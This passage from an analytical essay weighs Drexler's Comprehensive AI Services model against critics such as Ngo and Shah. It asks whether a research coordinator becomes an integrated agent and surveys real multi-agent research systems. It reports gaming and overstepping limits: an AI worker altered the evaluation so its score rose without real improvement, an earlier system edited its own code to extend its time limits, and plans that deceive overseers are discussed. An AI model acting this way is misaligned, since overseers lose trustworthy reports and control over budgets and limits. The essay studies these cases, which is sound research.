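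The evidence gives much less support to the idea that specialised services will outperform a generalist. The gains in coding came from more checking, fresh contexts and tidier code, none of which requires agents with different abilities. In Anthropic's preferred design, one general agent reads specialist instructions when it needs them. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams of mixed models on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. These were all general models, so the experiment is weak evidence about services trained for a particular job.

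Identical copies also don't provide the diversity that Drexler wanted for checking. Lattimer and colleagues acknowledge that closely related models share many errors. The checks in the mathematics experiment probably caught careless mistakes, but they may have missed ones that came from the model's training.

Some of the evidence for single agents looks more like evidence for services. The agents that started afresh on old code each worked for three hours, then left their code and notes for a successor that remembered nothing else. This setup consists of bounded jobs joined by handoffs, though Lyu and colleagues class it as single-agent because only one agent works at a time. It made faster progress at first than one agent that kept its whole history.

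## Does the coordinator have to become an integrated agent?

Bounded jobs joined by handoffs still need something to decide what the next job is. In the long coding runs that was easy, because the goal never changed: the new program had to behave like the original. In research, a result can change what the project is about. Critics of CAIS can turn this into an argument:

1. Nobody can fully divide a research project in advance, because results change what needs doing.
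2. Revising the division requires an understanding of the whole project.
3. A component that has this understanding, and authority over the other services for as long as the project lasts, is a long-range planner.
4. CAIS should make such a planner unnecessary, so a lab that coordinates its services well has rebuilt an integrated agent under another name.

If the argument is right, making coordination easier doesn't help defenders of CAIS much, because the lab does so by building the kind of system they wanted to avoid.

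### A surprising result

Suppose that the odd training curve in the document-ordering experiment belongs to the run that crashed, and that this run ends with the lowest error of all six. It trained on short documents first until the crash, and on reshuffled documents after the restart. The lab set out to compare two orderings, but the run with the best result didn't follow either one from start to finish.

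The original plan has no task for this. A lab can prepare for several outcomes, but with three possible outcomes at each of six stages, a complete plan has 3^6 = 729 paths. Even a plan covering all of them wouldn't have helped, since nobody had thought of switching the order halfway through a run.

The next step depends on why the run did well. The switch may work better than either ordering, in which case the lab needs new runs that switch at different points. The restart may have reset a training setting, which somebody could check in the code. The run may have trained on more text than the others, as in the appendix that the search service left out. Or the result may be luck, since the restarted run would still come out best one time in six if ordering made no difference. To list these explanations, a component needs facts from the search, coding, experiment and analysis services. To choose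 among them, it also needs to know what the lab is trying to find out and how much money is left.

Suppose the coordinator decides to pursue the switch. It holds back the paper, tells the coding service to make the switch deliberate, sends the search service to look for work on mixed orderings, and spends the remaining budget on new runs. It has given the project a new aim and will have to remember why for the next month. In this role it looks a lot like a scientist with six assistants. An integrated agent would have had to make the same decisions, but it might have known about the reshuffling without asking.

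### Ngo's overseer

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) contains an early version of this argument. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, thinks that many complex tasks don't separate into parts. His example is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression drew on conversations and background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how CAIS would split the understanding of an idea among several services, or how one service that did the understanding would work with another that did the writing.

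Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, the interfaces between modules, not to modules themselves. He thinks people don't know what the best internal structures look like, and that systems that learn their own will do better. He points out that if any part that computes something useful counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would count as one too.

Ngo calls the coordinator an overseer, meaning a service trained to combine the others for arbitrary tasks. In training, developers score a system's behaviour over a period called an episode, and Ngo accepts that short episodes are enough for many services. An overseer would need superhuman planning, broad knowledge of the world and probably arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If developers score a lab's overseer after an hour, it has no reason to save money for repeating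 a result. To score it on whether the result holds up, they need an episode of several months. If an overseer has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them.

Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. He wrote that the real disagreement would then be about how well such an overseer could compete. Shah, who defended parts of CAIS in the discussion that followed, said this was the right reply and agreed that the dispute depends on how far tasks can be broken up.

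Language models have since weakened one part of Ngo's case. Drexler observes in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, the 2023 update to his report, that models can acquire broad knowledge of the world while learning little or nothing from their own actions. A coordinator can therefore understand a good deal about a project without training on arbitrarily long episodes. But Drexler also says that, depending on the prompt, models can readily play the part of a system with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest. Short training episodes therefore no longer do much to ensure that a coordinator will think only about the short term.

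### Will integrated systems replace modular ones?

Shah's main objection comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, engineers first built systems from separate modules, then got much better results from end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole task from raw input to final output. Shah saw the same change under way in robotics and expected it to continue.

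In a later restatement, Shah said that for every task, modular systems usually do better until data, computing power and model size pass some threshold, after which integrated systems do better. The threshold is higher for harder tasks, so at any given time modular systems handle the most complex tasks that AI can do at all. Integrated systems gradually take over those tasks, while modular systems move on to harder ones. Shah expected this to continue until AI is a little beyond human level, and made no prediction after that.

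The recent advice to fold subagents into one agent for routine business work fits this pattern well, but the coordinator argument fits it less well. If Shah is right, integrated systems should take over routine research first, because it has plenty of training examples. According to the coordinator argument, though, an integrated agent is most necessary in novel research, where surprises keep changing the plan. Shah also limits the claim to situations like those a system trained on, and grants that modular systems cope better with unfamiliar ones. A lab may have records of thousands of ordinary training runs, but it will have very few of crashes that suggested a new method.

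Drexler replied to Shah by email that any mechanism that integrates skills inside an opaque agent should work equally well between services. For example, services could exchange vectors instead of sentences, and developers could jointly train services that often work together. He also expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, because the tasks have little to do with one another. Shah suspected that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, though he admitted he had no real argument for this. He mentioned academics who make large contributions by carrying ideas from one field to another.

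One commenter proposed testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, then training them together. If the connections grow strong, the two tasks have something in common. A test using coding and analysis, which overlap much more, would be more relevant to the lab.

### Training the services together

Another commenter asked why developers have to choose between services and end-to-end training. Suppose a keyboard's auto-correction, a translation system and several text classifiers all rely on one language service. Each could send its errors back to that service, which would adjust to serve them all better.

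Applied to the lab, this would work as follows. The search service has adjustable settings θ and hands over a summary z, and L measures the error in the project's final result. End-to-end training adjusts θ according to

dL/dθ = (dL/dz) × (dz/dθ).

The first factor is how the summary affects the final error, and the second is how the settings affect the summary. When developers train a search service alone, they score its summaries directly and don't use the first factor. If they trained it with the other services, it could learn to mention that a method's earlier success came from extra text, because omitting such facts tends to make later results worse.

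This would address one of the hardest coordination costs to reduce, the loss of context in summaries. But it is hard to do in practice because the formula requires z to change smoothly, and English sentences don't. The services would have to exchange vectors, or developers would have to estimate the effect of each summary by trial and error over many projects. Projects that take weeks and produce only one final score provide very few trials.

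The commenter conjectured that if a network of services amounts to one large calculation, possibly with random steps, then training it end to end makes it equivalent to an agent that maximises some utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. The commenter doubted that many real networks are like this, particularly if services can create new services as they run, and saw modular and end-to-end systems as two ends of a spectrum. Shah broadly agreed, but warned that the services' shared language would become more specialised and harder for people to understand.

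Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Shah pointed out elsewhere, so being equivalent to some maximiser means little on its own. Which score the services share matters more. If the lab trained all six on whether reviewers accept the paper, the search service might learn to leave out the appendix on purpose, because mentioning it could make the project fail. Joint training can therefore lower coordination costs by giving separate services a common goal, but this can also make them more like one agent.

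One of Drexler's examples in favour of specialisation shows the same tension. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands, and these networks came to specialise during training. Drexler rightly takes this as evidence that even a seemingly indivisible task leads to a division of labour. But the specialisms were peculiar, and they emerged from training without any engineer choosing them, which is what Ngo expected of the best systems.

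### Drexler's answers

Drexler's most direct answer is that managing specialists takes only a small part of their knowledge. That is plausible while the work goes as expected. But a surprise often means that a detail inside one service has started to matter to another, and nobody can predict which detail it will be. The answer is therefore weakest in the cases the critics care about.

He also accepts much of what the critics say about how the coordinator would look from outside, describing it as "modeling behaviors one might have attributed to aligned AGI agents". But he rejects the idea that a system that behaves this way must be an AGI agent underneath. He lists five assumptions behind the traditional picture of a superintelligent agent, and few of them need to hold for the coordinator in the document-ordering experiment.

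| Traditional superintelligent agent | The lab's coordinator |
|---|---|
| Exists as an individual, not as a system of components | Could be either |
| Learns from its own experience, not from pooled data | Keeps notes on the project, but developers train it on pooled data |
| Develops by modifying itself | Developers build and update it |
| Exists continuously | Runs for a month or two |
| Pursues goals in the world, not specific tasks | Has one question to answer, on a fixed budget |

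Another of his arguments concerns the whole system. Critics often assume that a group of rational agents will act as one, and Drexler replies that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents. A small vote shows why. Suppose that three services rank the lab's options after the surprise:

- The search service prefers testing the switch, then repeating the run, then checking the code.
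- The coding service prefers repeating the run, then checking the code, then testing the switch.
- The analysis service prefers checking the code, then testing the switch, then repeating the run.

The group votes two to one for testing the switch over repeating the run, for repeating the run over checking the code, and for checking the code over testing the switch. Each service ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking describes the group. Drexler adds that an outsider can deal with each service separately, unlike the parts of a single agent, for instance by asking one service to criticise another's proposal.

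These points are correct, but they don't remove the need for a coordinator. A group with no common preferences can still have a boss, and the circular vote is a good reason to appoint one, because something has to decide which experiment comes first.

Drexler leaves the question open. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that combinations of services could produce unintended agent-like behaviour. He calls for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on the agents that might emerge from them. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he maintains that a system of services isn't equivalent to a single maximising agent, but describes the arrival of language models as "far from reassuring" on this point, because they could readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

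### Splitting the coordinator

Defenders of CAIS can also say that the coordinator can be split into several components. Drexler describes such a split for engineering design. One service turns a conversation with the client into an informal description, and another turns that description into a technical specification. A third part generates designs and scores them in simulation, and a shared library stores designs for later use. No component has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world.

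The lab could divide its coordinator in a similar way. One service keeps a record of the project's findings and the reasons for each decision. Another reads the record and proposes experiments, a critic looks for flaws in the proposals, and a budget service decides what to pay for. Each works for an hour and then stops. After the surprising result, the proposer suggests switching the order deliberately. The critic objects that one good run in six proves little, and the budget service pays for two short repeats first. Engineering has an advantage here because a simulation can score a design against its specification, while nothing comparable can score a research plan when the question is changing.

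The plan still has to be kept somewhere, but a file can do this. The fresh agents in the long coding runs worked from only the code and some notes, so a project can continue without any single agent running throughout.

Storing a plan in a file doesn't ensure that later sessions will follow it. Suppose several directions look about equally promising, and each session's new proposer has a 10% chance of preferring a different direction from the previous proposer's. Over 50 sessions, the lab would change direction five times on average, and the chance of it never changing would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. To prevent this, the lab could record the reasons for its current direction and require new evidence before any change. But then the record and its successive readers would together behave like a long-range planner, even though no reader lasts more than an hour.

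Wei Dai and Shah disagreed about whether such an arrangement is any safer. Shah described a plan maker that thinks for an hour and a plan executor that carries out the next step of whatever plan exists. Both are bounded, and Shah at first thought the pair would have no reason to develop the subgoals that make powerful agents dangerous, such as deceiving anyone who might stop them. Wei Dai asked why an hour-long session on curing cancer couldn't produce a plan that includes deceiving people. Shah withdrew the claim and said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan instead of the service. That still seemed better to Shah, because people can read a plan before anything carries it out. Wei Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry, who would remove that review.

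The split limits authority, since the proposer can't pay for its own experiments and the budget service can't propose any. Drexler would leave the important choices to people because, he argues, a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options. Ngo expects competition to weaken this arrangement, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice only slows the company. Shah compared the human role to following a navigation app while checking that it doesn't choose a closed road. Ngo replied that in this case the AI is the chief executive and the people are the board of directors. In a research lab, a board that can refuse money or end the project still limits the AI's authority, as long as its members understand the work well enough to know when to do so.

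### Could a coordinator that understands the specialists replace them?

Critics can also argue that a coordinator must understand both the coding service and the analysis service to pass results between them. A coordinator that understands both, they would say, could do both jobs, so the specialists are unnecessary.

Understanding a result often takes less skill than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, once a coordinator learns that the program reshuffles documents after a restart, it can conclude that the crashed run no longer tests the original method, even if it couldn't write the program itself.

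The coordinator needs more skill when the message leaves something out. In the original example, no service mentioned the reshuffling, and a coordinator would have asked about it only if it knew that training programs sometimes do this. Judging an untested idea also takes skill, and the coordinator may need nearly as much expertise for this as the service that had the idea. In Epoch AI's research test, Claude Fable 5.1 gave up too early even on a method that worked.

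With general models, the coordinator could often do the specialists' jobs itself. Ngo expected something like this in 2019. He argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so combining services that need similar faculties into one system would be more efficient. That system could then, he argued, pick up new tasks without retraining. Drexler conceded in 2023 that one model can have broad functionality, which also suggests that a coordinator could do the specialists' work.

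But one model can still do many separate jobs, and a lab may want it to because this allows fresh contexts, parallel work or cheaper workers. A translator needs wide knowledge of the world, yet its task is finished once the text is translated. Similarly, a coordinator may know enough to write the code but only have to decide which code the lab needs. So this argument counts against specialists with different skills, and much less against bounded tasks.

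### Routine and novel research

How far the argument applies depends on whether the research is routine or novel. A routine project repeats a familiar kind of study on new material, such as comparing the same two orderings in a larger model, while a novel project may have to change its question along the way.

| Claim | Routine research | Novel research |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully divide the work in advance | Mostly false, because a standard plan with a few branches will do | True |
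| Revising the division takes an understanding of the whole project | Only when a fault involves several services | Mostly true, because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter |
| One lasting component must hold both the understanding and the authority | False | Not strictly true, but a split coordinator may do worse |
| A planner that lasts for the whole project is the kind of agent CAIS should avoid | False | False while the project has a fixed budget and an end |

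The argument that the coordinator has to become an integrated agent fails at its first step for routine research, because the coordinator can follow a plan that people or another service wrote beforehand and ask for help when something doesn't fit the plan.

The critics are right that novel research requires the system as a whole to plan over a long period. They haven't shown that a single component has to do it, since a series of new planners can work from a shared record and other services can control the money. Ngo raised the question in 2019 of whether that works as well as one continuing planner, and neither side in that debate had measurements to answer it. The more often surprises depend on small details, the more code and raw data a coordinator will have to read for itself. At some point it is doing much of the research and becomes an integrated agent in the ordinary sense of a system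 that both plans a project and carries it out.

In both kinds of research, the coordinator need not be the AGI agent Drexler was arguing against, since a system with one project and a fixed budget still fits his description of a service. That could change when the project ends and someone or something has to choose the next one. The coordinator remains a service if people make that choice. But if it chooses its own projects year after year, with a budget that grows with its successes, its work no longer has an end and it differs little from an AGI agent.

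## How much of an agent is the coordinator in current research systems?

Critics of CAIS expect the coordinator of a research project to become an integrated agent in all but name. To check whether this has happened in real systems, we can break "agent" down into questions with observable answers:

- Does the coordinator keep a plan and a memory for the whole project?
- May it change the division of work, or even the goal?
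- Does it control resources, such as money, computing time and the number of subagents?
- Can it do the components' work itself?
- Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The answers can differ within one system. In the document-ordering experiment, a simple program that passes each service's output to the next would get a no on every question. A coordinator that drops the original comparison and spends the remaining budget on a new idea would get a yes on at least the first three. Knowing a system's design is usually enough to answer the first four questions, but answering the fifth takes an experiment, or at least a careful thought experiment.

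### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it fits perfectly, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

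Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time. Trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that has learned about the ice should try to go left, even though the cheese is usually on the right. If it does, it is an agent under this definition. A clockwork mouse that always heads right is not, although it did equally well on the original ice.

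A lab could run a similar test on its coordinator by swapping two connections, so that requests for analysis reach the search service and requests for papers reach the analysis service. A fixed script would keep sending training curves to the search service, while a coordinator that adapts would redirect its requests in response to the odd replies or a message about the swap.

The answer can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself, but it is part of one that includes its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and developers reward the results. The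 training process counts as an agent, but the trained system generally doesn't because its behaviour is usually fixed once training ends.

Language models are harder to classify. A model's weights stay fixed while it coordinates a project, but it can still read in a message that two services have swapped places and act accordingly. One could call this a change of policy, or a single fixed policy that takes the message as an input.

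### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their version of the example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see it, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer assumes that the mouse wants cheese, allows for it being imperfect at getting it, and assumes nothing else. The best such prediction gives an 80% chance to the side with the cheese. The measure is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a random guess:

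(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the same, because that is just as unlikely by chance, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system that can't affect an outcome scores 0 for any goal that depends only on that outcome.

Scores add up over a sequence of decisions. If the lab's coordinator made 50 separate choices of this kind and got 80% of them right, it would score about 9.6, far more than a mouse that makes one perfect choice. A long project therefore gives stronger evidence of a goal than a short one. Comparisons between coordinators make sense only if they face similar numbers of decisions and options.

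The two approaches can give different results. A thermostat that always does the right thing gets the maximum score for keeping a room comfortable, but on its own it fails Kenton's test. The score also depends on which goals the observer thinks to check. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the measure on conceptual and technical grounds and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

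Both are also much less demanding than what critics of CAIS have in mind. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo (2020) describes agency in a much stronger sense than theirs, in which a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A coordinator could pass the causal test by redirecting a few requests and still have no aims beyond the current job.

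### The Agentic Scientist

The company Sakana AI built a system that takes computational research from a written brief to a finished paper. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a setup step followed by three phases:

1. Setup. People supply a starting program, a second program that scores candidates, and a contract that says how the scoring works and what a candidate must look like. Agents can also draft these from a brief, after which other agents review the design and run tests.
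2. Investigation. Several workers take research cycles from a shared queue until a fixed budget runs out. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, without running any experiments. A second agent writes the code, tests it and gathers evidence for each item on the checklist. A correct program with a higher score replaces the worker's previous best, and workers share their conclusions between cycles.
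3. Evidence. Agents study the best program by removing one change at a time. A separate agent filters out proposals that are irrelevant, impractical or alter several things at once.
4. Writing. One agent writes the paper and links its claims to their sources. An independent auditor with a read-only copy of the files looks for exaggerations, and the writer corrects them.

A component called the meta-controller manages the workers and enforces the checks, but it doesn't seem to do much controlling in the sense that worried Ngo. The phases follow a fixed order, the workers propose the hypotheses, and a numerical rule picks the winner. If this system had run the document-ordering experiment and a crashed run had done best, a worker could have based its next hypothesis on that surprising result, but the meta-controller would not have decided to turn it into a new project.

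The system as a whole is more like an agent than its coordinator is. If people changed the scoring program to reward speed instead of accuracy, the same queue and rule would select faster programs. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where components that aren't agents can combine into a system that pursues a goal.

In one test, the task was to improve the program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, a worker also changed how the program tested the result, for example by having the small model answer each question several times and taking a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions were to improve the training, but they did not prohibit changing the evaluation. Neither the scoring program nor the checklists detected the change, and people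 found it only in a later audit. Assuming that the system's goal was to raise the score would have predicted these runs better than assuming that it was to improve the training, as people intended.

### Does reliability depend on the coordinating layer?

Lange and colleagues conclude that reliable research depends on the coordinating layer as well as the base model. They base this partly on ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what difference it makes. Most of these used the same mathematics task, with three runs of each version.

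Two workers that could read each other's conclusions through shared memory improved faster than two that couldn't, and their scores stayed closer together. But the difference between the final best scores wasn't statistically significant.

Two workers matched one worker's best score in less than half the time. Four workers did no better than two, perhaps because they concentrated on similar ideas.

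**Base model.** Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at 75% lower cost, even after the researchers excluded the individual programs that had changed the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its instructions so literally that it never tuned the settings of its new algorithms, which limited its performance. Each model ran in different coding software, which may explain part of the difference. But on five other tasks, changing the software mattered less than changing the model.

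The checklist experiment used a different task. The system had to train an image classifier by error diffusion, a method that avoids backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. With a loose checklist that didn't explicitly ban backpropagation, the system reached 96.9% accuracy but failed to implement error diffusion. With an explicit ban, it implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. A stricter checklist narrowed the search, and accuracy was 97.1%.

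The checklist result is the best evidence for the claim about reliability, since the failure would not have been visible from the accuracy alone. It also shows how much depends on people, because the researchers chose the wording. The other results mostly show that coordination saves time. None of these experiments tests the same model working alone on the same budget, without any coordinating layer.

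*YouRA* (2026) tests a research system with and without its independent controller on three base models. Without the controller, the system scored clearly below two competing research systems, MLR-Agent and AI Scientist-v2, when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. With the newer Sonnet 4.6, it stayed above both, although it still did worse than with the controller. The stronger model partly made up for the missing controller. If that pattern continues, a separate coordinating layer will matter less as models improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

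### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system for answering research questions, described in June 2025, gives the coordinator much more discretion. A lead agent works out a strategy, saves the plan to memory and starts subagents that search for different things in parallel. Each subagent has its own context and sends back a summary of what it found. The lead agent can then start more subagents or write the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a further agent that handles citations.

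The lead agent controls how much work gets done, and it didn't always judge this well. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers say that early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question.

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own tests. The gain is relative, so the team would have scored about 76 if the single agent had scored 40. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the search and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

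The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Constellation Research, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. When Kim and colleagues gave both designs the same budget, adding a coordinator made no difference on web research.

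Because the lead agent and the single agent in the comparison were the same model, the lead agent could have attempted the whole job itself. It delegated to get more searching done, not because it lacked a skill. In this respect it is close to an integrated agent with assistants, but it answers one question from a user and then stops, whereas the lab's coordinator would have to run a project for a month.

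Both models in the comparison are now several generations old. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, now includes ready-made subagents for exploring and planning and lets users define others. More recently, Anthropic has advised business customers to use fewer subagents, though it has kept them in its own research system.

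### Training a coordinator on results

Anthropic's engineers described a lead agent that they steered largely through instructions. The Chinese company Moonshot instead used reinforcement learning to train the coordinator of Kimi K2.5's "agent swarm". Starting a subagent is one of the actions the coordinator learns to take. According to Zhang, Moonshot reports that the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and the later K2.6 up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

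The reward during training has three parts:

reward = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The first part, r_perf, depends on how well the swarm does the task. The second rewards parallel work, and the third rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Suppose both weights start at 0.2 and every part of the reward is either 0 or 1. An untrained coordinator that does everything itself and fails receives a reward of 0. If it splits the work and its subagents finish, but the overall task still fails, it receives 0.4. It therefore learns to try splitting the work before it can do so successfully. Once the weights reach zero, both failures receive 0, and splitting the work raises the reward only if it improves the result.

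A coordinator could also make work look parallel without saving any time. Moonshot discourages this with a measure called critical steps, which counts the steps taken by the slowest subagent at each stage. Four subagents that take 10 steps each add 10 critical steps. If one takes 37 steps and the others take one each, they add 37, although the total is 40 in both cases.

A coordinator that follows instructions divides the work in ways that its developers thought of or that it picked up from human writing. Training a coordinator on the final result can teach it divisions that nobody would have written down, and can teach it to drop divisions that people like but that don't help. By Kenton's definition, this training process is an agent. If the subagents became bad at searching, a retrained coordinator would presumably rely on them less. We can't infer from this how the finished coordinator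 would react if the subagents got worse during a project.

It also gives the final score a lot of influence over a lot of decisions. In a common method, developers have the system attempt the same task several times and compare each result R with the average. Every decision in an attempt then gets the same signal,

A = R − average R.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Every decision in a successful attempt then gets +0.75, including the decision to start a subagent that did nothing useful. Every decision in a failed attempt gets −0.25, including the good ones. Over many attempts, the credit given to useless decisions tends to average out, but Zhang argues that this gets harder as attempts get longer. Most academic experiments train on 10 to 100 steps. A research project would take far more steps and produce far fewer final scores.

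Ngo predicts that a coordinator would need very long training episodes. Kimi's figures suggest that developers are moving toward such episodes, but Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training. Even a 1,500-step task is only one task, so training on it doesn't by itself reward a coordinator for pursuing a goal from one project to the next.

Outcome training can also produce a coordinator that is hardly a planner. Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026), in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, trained a system called GRADE to answer exam-style questions. Four small networks select which expert models to use, how many levels of the hierarchy to use, which experts may read each other's messages and which results to drop. During training, all four learn from whether the answer was correct. GRADE scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.8 points more than the best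 competing system, with about 40% fewer active parameters. But it makes its decisions within a single question and its memory stays fixed after training, so it has no plan to carry from one question to the next.

### Who sets the goal and the stopping point?

The table compares the coordinators of the three main systems.

| | The Agentic Scientist | Anthropic's research system (2025) | Kimi K2.5's agent swarm |
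|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep a plan and memory? | Workers share a memory, but the phases are fixed | Yes, for one question | Within one task, probably; beyond that, unknown |
| May it change the division of work? | No, though workers choose their hypotheses | Yes | Yes |
| May it change the goal? | No | Not by design | Not by design |
| Does it control resources? | No, people fix the number of cycles | It chooses how many subagents to start | It chooses how many subagents to start, up to 100 |
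| Can it do the components' work? | It has no such role | Yes | Probably, as a general model |
| Would it respond to different effects? | Probably not, but the whole system would | Probably, but untested | Its training would; afterwards, untested |
| Who sets the goal? | People | The user | The user |
| What ends the work? | The budget, then a fixed series of checks | The lead agent's judgement | Unknown |

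People set the goal in all three. The Agentic Scientist can draft a task from a brief, but Lange and colleagues say that this works for simple problems and may fail for larger ones. People also made the biggest change of direction in the error-diffusion project, which led to a conference paper. After the system succeeded at classifying images, the researchers moved its best program to controlling simulated robots and added a rule to the checklist. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which a coordinating agent keeps a research plan and a lasting memory, while scientists remain responsible for defining the problem and judging the results.

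How the coordinator decides when to stop is less clear. Zhang divides coordination into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which one to give the work to, how they communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. In the survey, which covers work up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. A coordinator may still learn a habit of stopping at a certain point if it is rewarded for good results. The lack of explicit training is a problem for research because a coordinator that stops at the first good result may publish a chance finding, and one that never stops uses up the budget.

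Some developers leave some of the coordination decisions to an ordinary program. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), the coordinator can plan the work, create tasks, check on them, wait for them, and read and write on a shared message board. The surrounding program sets the time limit and allows at most 16 subagents. It also withholds the tool for submitting the final report until a series of checks has passed. For one of these checks, the program waits, up to a time limit, for all tasks to end and all agents to become idle.

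Such limits help only if the system can't change them. Lange and colleagues recall that an earlier Sakana AI system edited its own code to extend its time limits. A coordinator could likewise raise a budget stored in a file it can edit.

Developers can also keep the coordinator from doing the components' work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators on eight kinds of task, such as finding the cause of a computer failure. The coordinator could create subagents and choose a model for each, but it couldn't use tools or answer the question itself, and it saw only part of the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33 points as a coordinator and 24 alone, although as a coordinator it could also call on other models.

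So a model can coordinate usefully without doing the work. But when a language model graded the coordinators, they scored lowest on combining the subagents' results, below dividing the work and delegating it. Combining results is also the task for which the lab's coordinator would most need to understand the specialists' work. A developer who wants better integration may therefore be tempted to also give the coordinator the raw data and tools, which would make it more like an integrated agent.

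*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) shows that the coordinator can be split in practice too. Its controller works in cycles of four stages: assessing what the workers have found, proposing next steps, evaluating the proposals and sending out new work. Each stage has its own instructions, context and permissions, and the stage that proposes work has no information about how much budget remains. Only a short summary carries over to the next cycle, though each stage can look up older results in a lasting memory. This is much like the lab's split coordinator, and it makes the first question harder to answer, because no stage holds the whole plan throughout, but the summary and the memory together let the controller pursue one.

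The fifth question is the least settled, because the three main systems' developers haven't reported testing how their coordinators respond when the effects of the coordinators' actions change. Rerunning whole research projects under altered conditions would be expensive, but a lab could save a project just before an important decision and replay it from there many times. In some replays, the coordinator would learn that repeated runs had become unreliable, or that two services had swapped roles. If its choices changed in ways that still served the project, that would be good evidence that it was acting for the sake of the result. If they didn't, it would be closer to the clockwork mouse, even if its original plan looked sensible.

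## If AI manages its own interfaces, can people still inspect them?

Replaying a coordinator's decisions is useful only if people can tell what information it had and what tasks it gave the other services. In CAIS, this information passes between components, where people can see it. If AI systems design their own interfaces to make coordination easier, people may no longer be able to read what passes through them.

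Those boundaries let people test, limit and check each component separately. Drexler adds that developers can restart a component from a saved copy so that it keeps nothing from earlier jobs. He says such controls can work even if nobody understands what happens inside the component, but people still need to know what goes in and what comes out.

### Do the best interfaces have to be unreadable?

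Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that interfaces specified by people, or even just understandable to them, will be "very uncompetitive" with ones that AI systems learn freely. He pointed out in 2019 that learned representations already outperformed human-made ones on fairly simple tasks.

People can understand an interface without having specified it. Requiring people to specify every interface would stop two agents from agreeing on a new file format by themselves, but requiring only that people understand it would let the agents invent the format and document it. English is also a learned interface that people can read, since language models learned it from data without anyone writing down the rules. Ngo's stronger claim is therefore the one to test, and a test could check whether models work together better when people can't read their messages.

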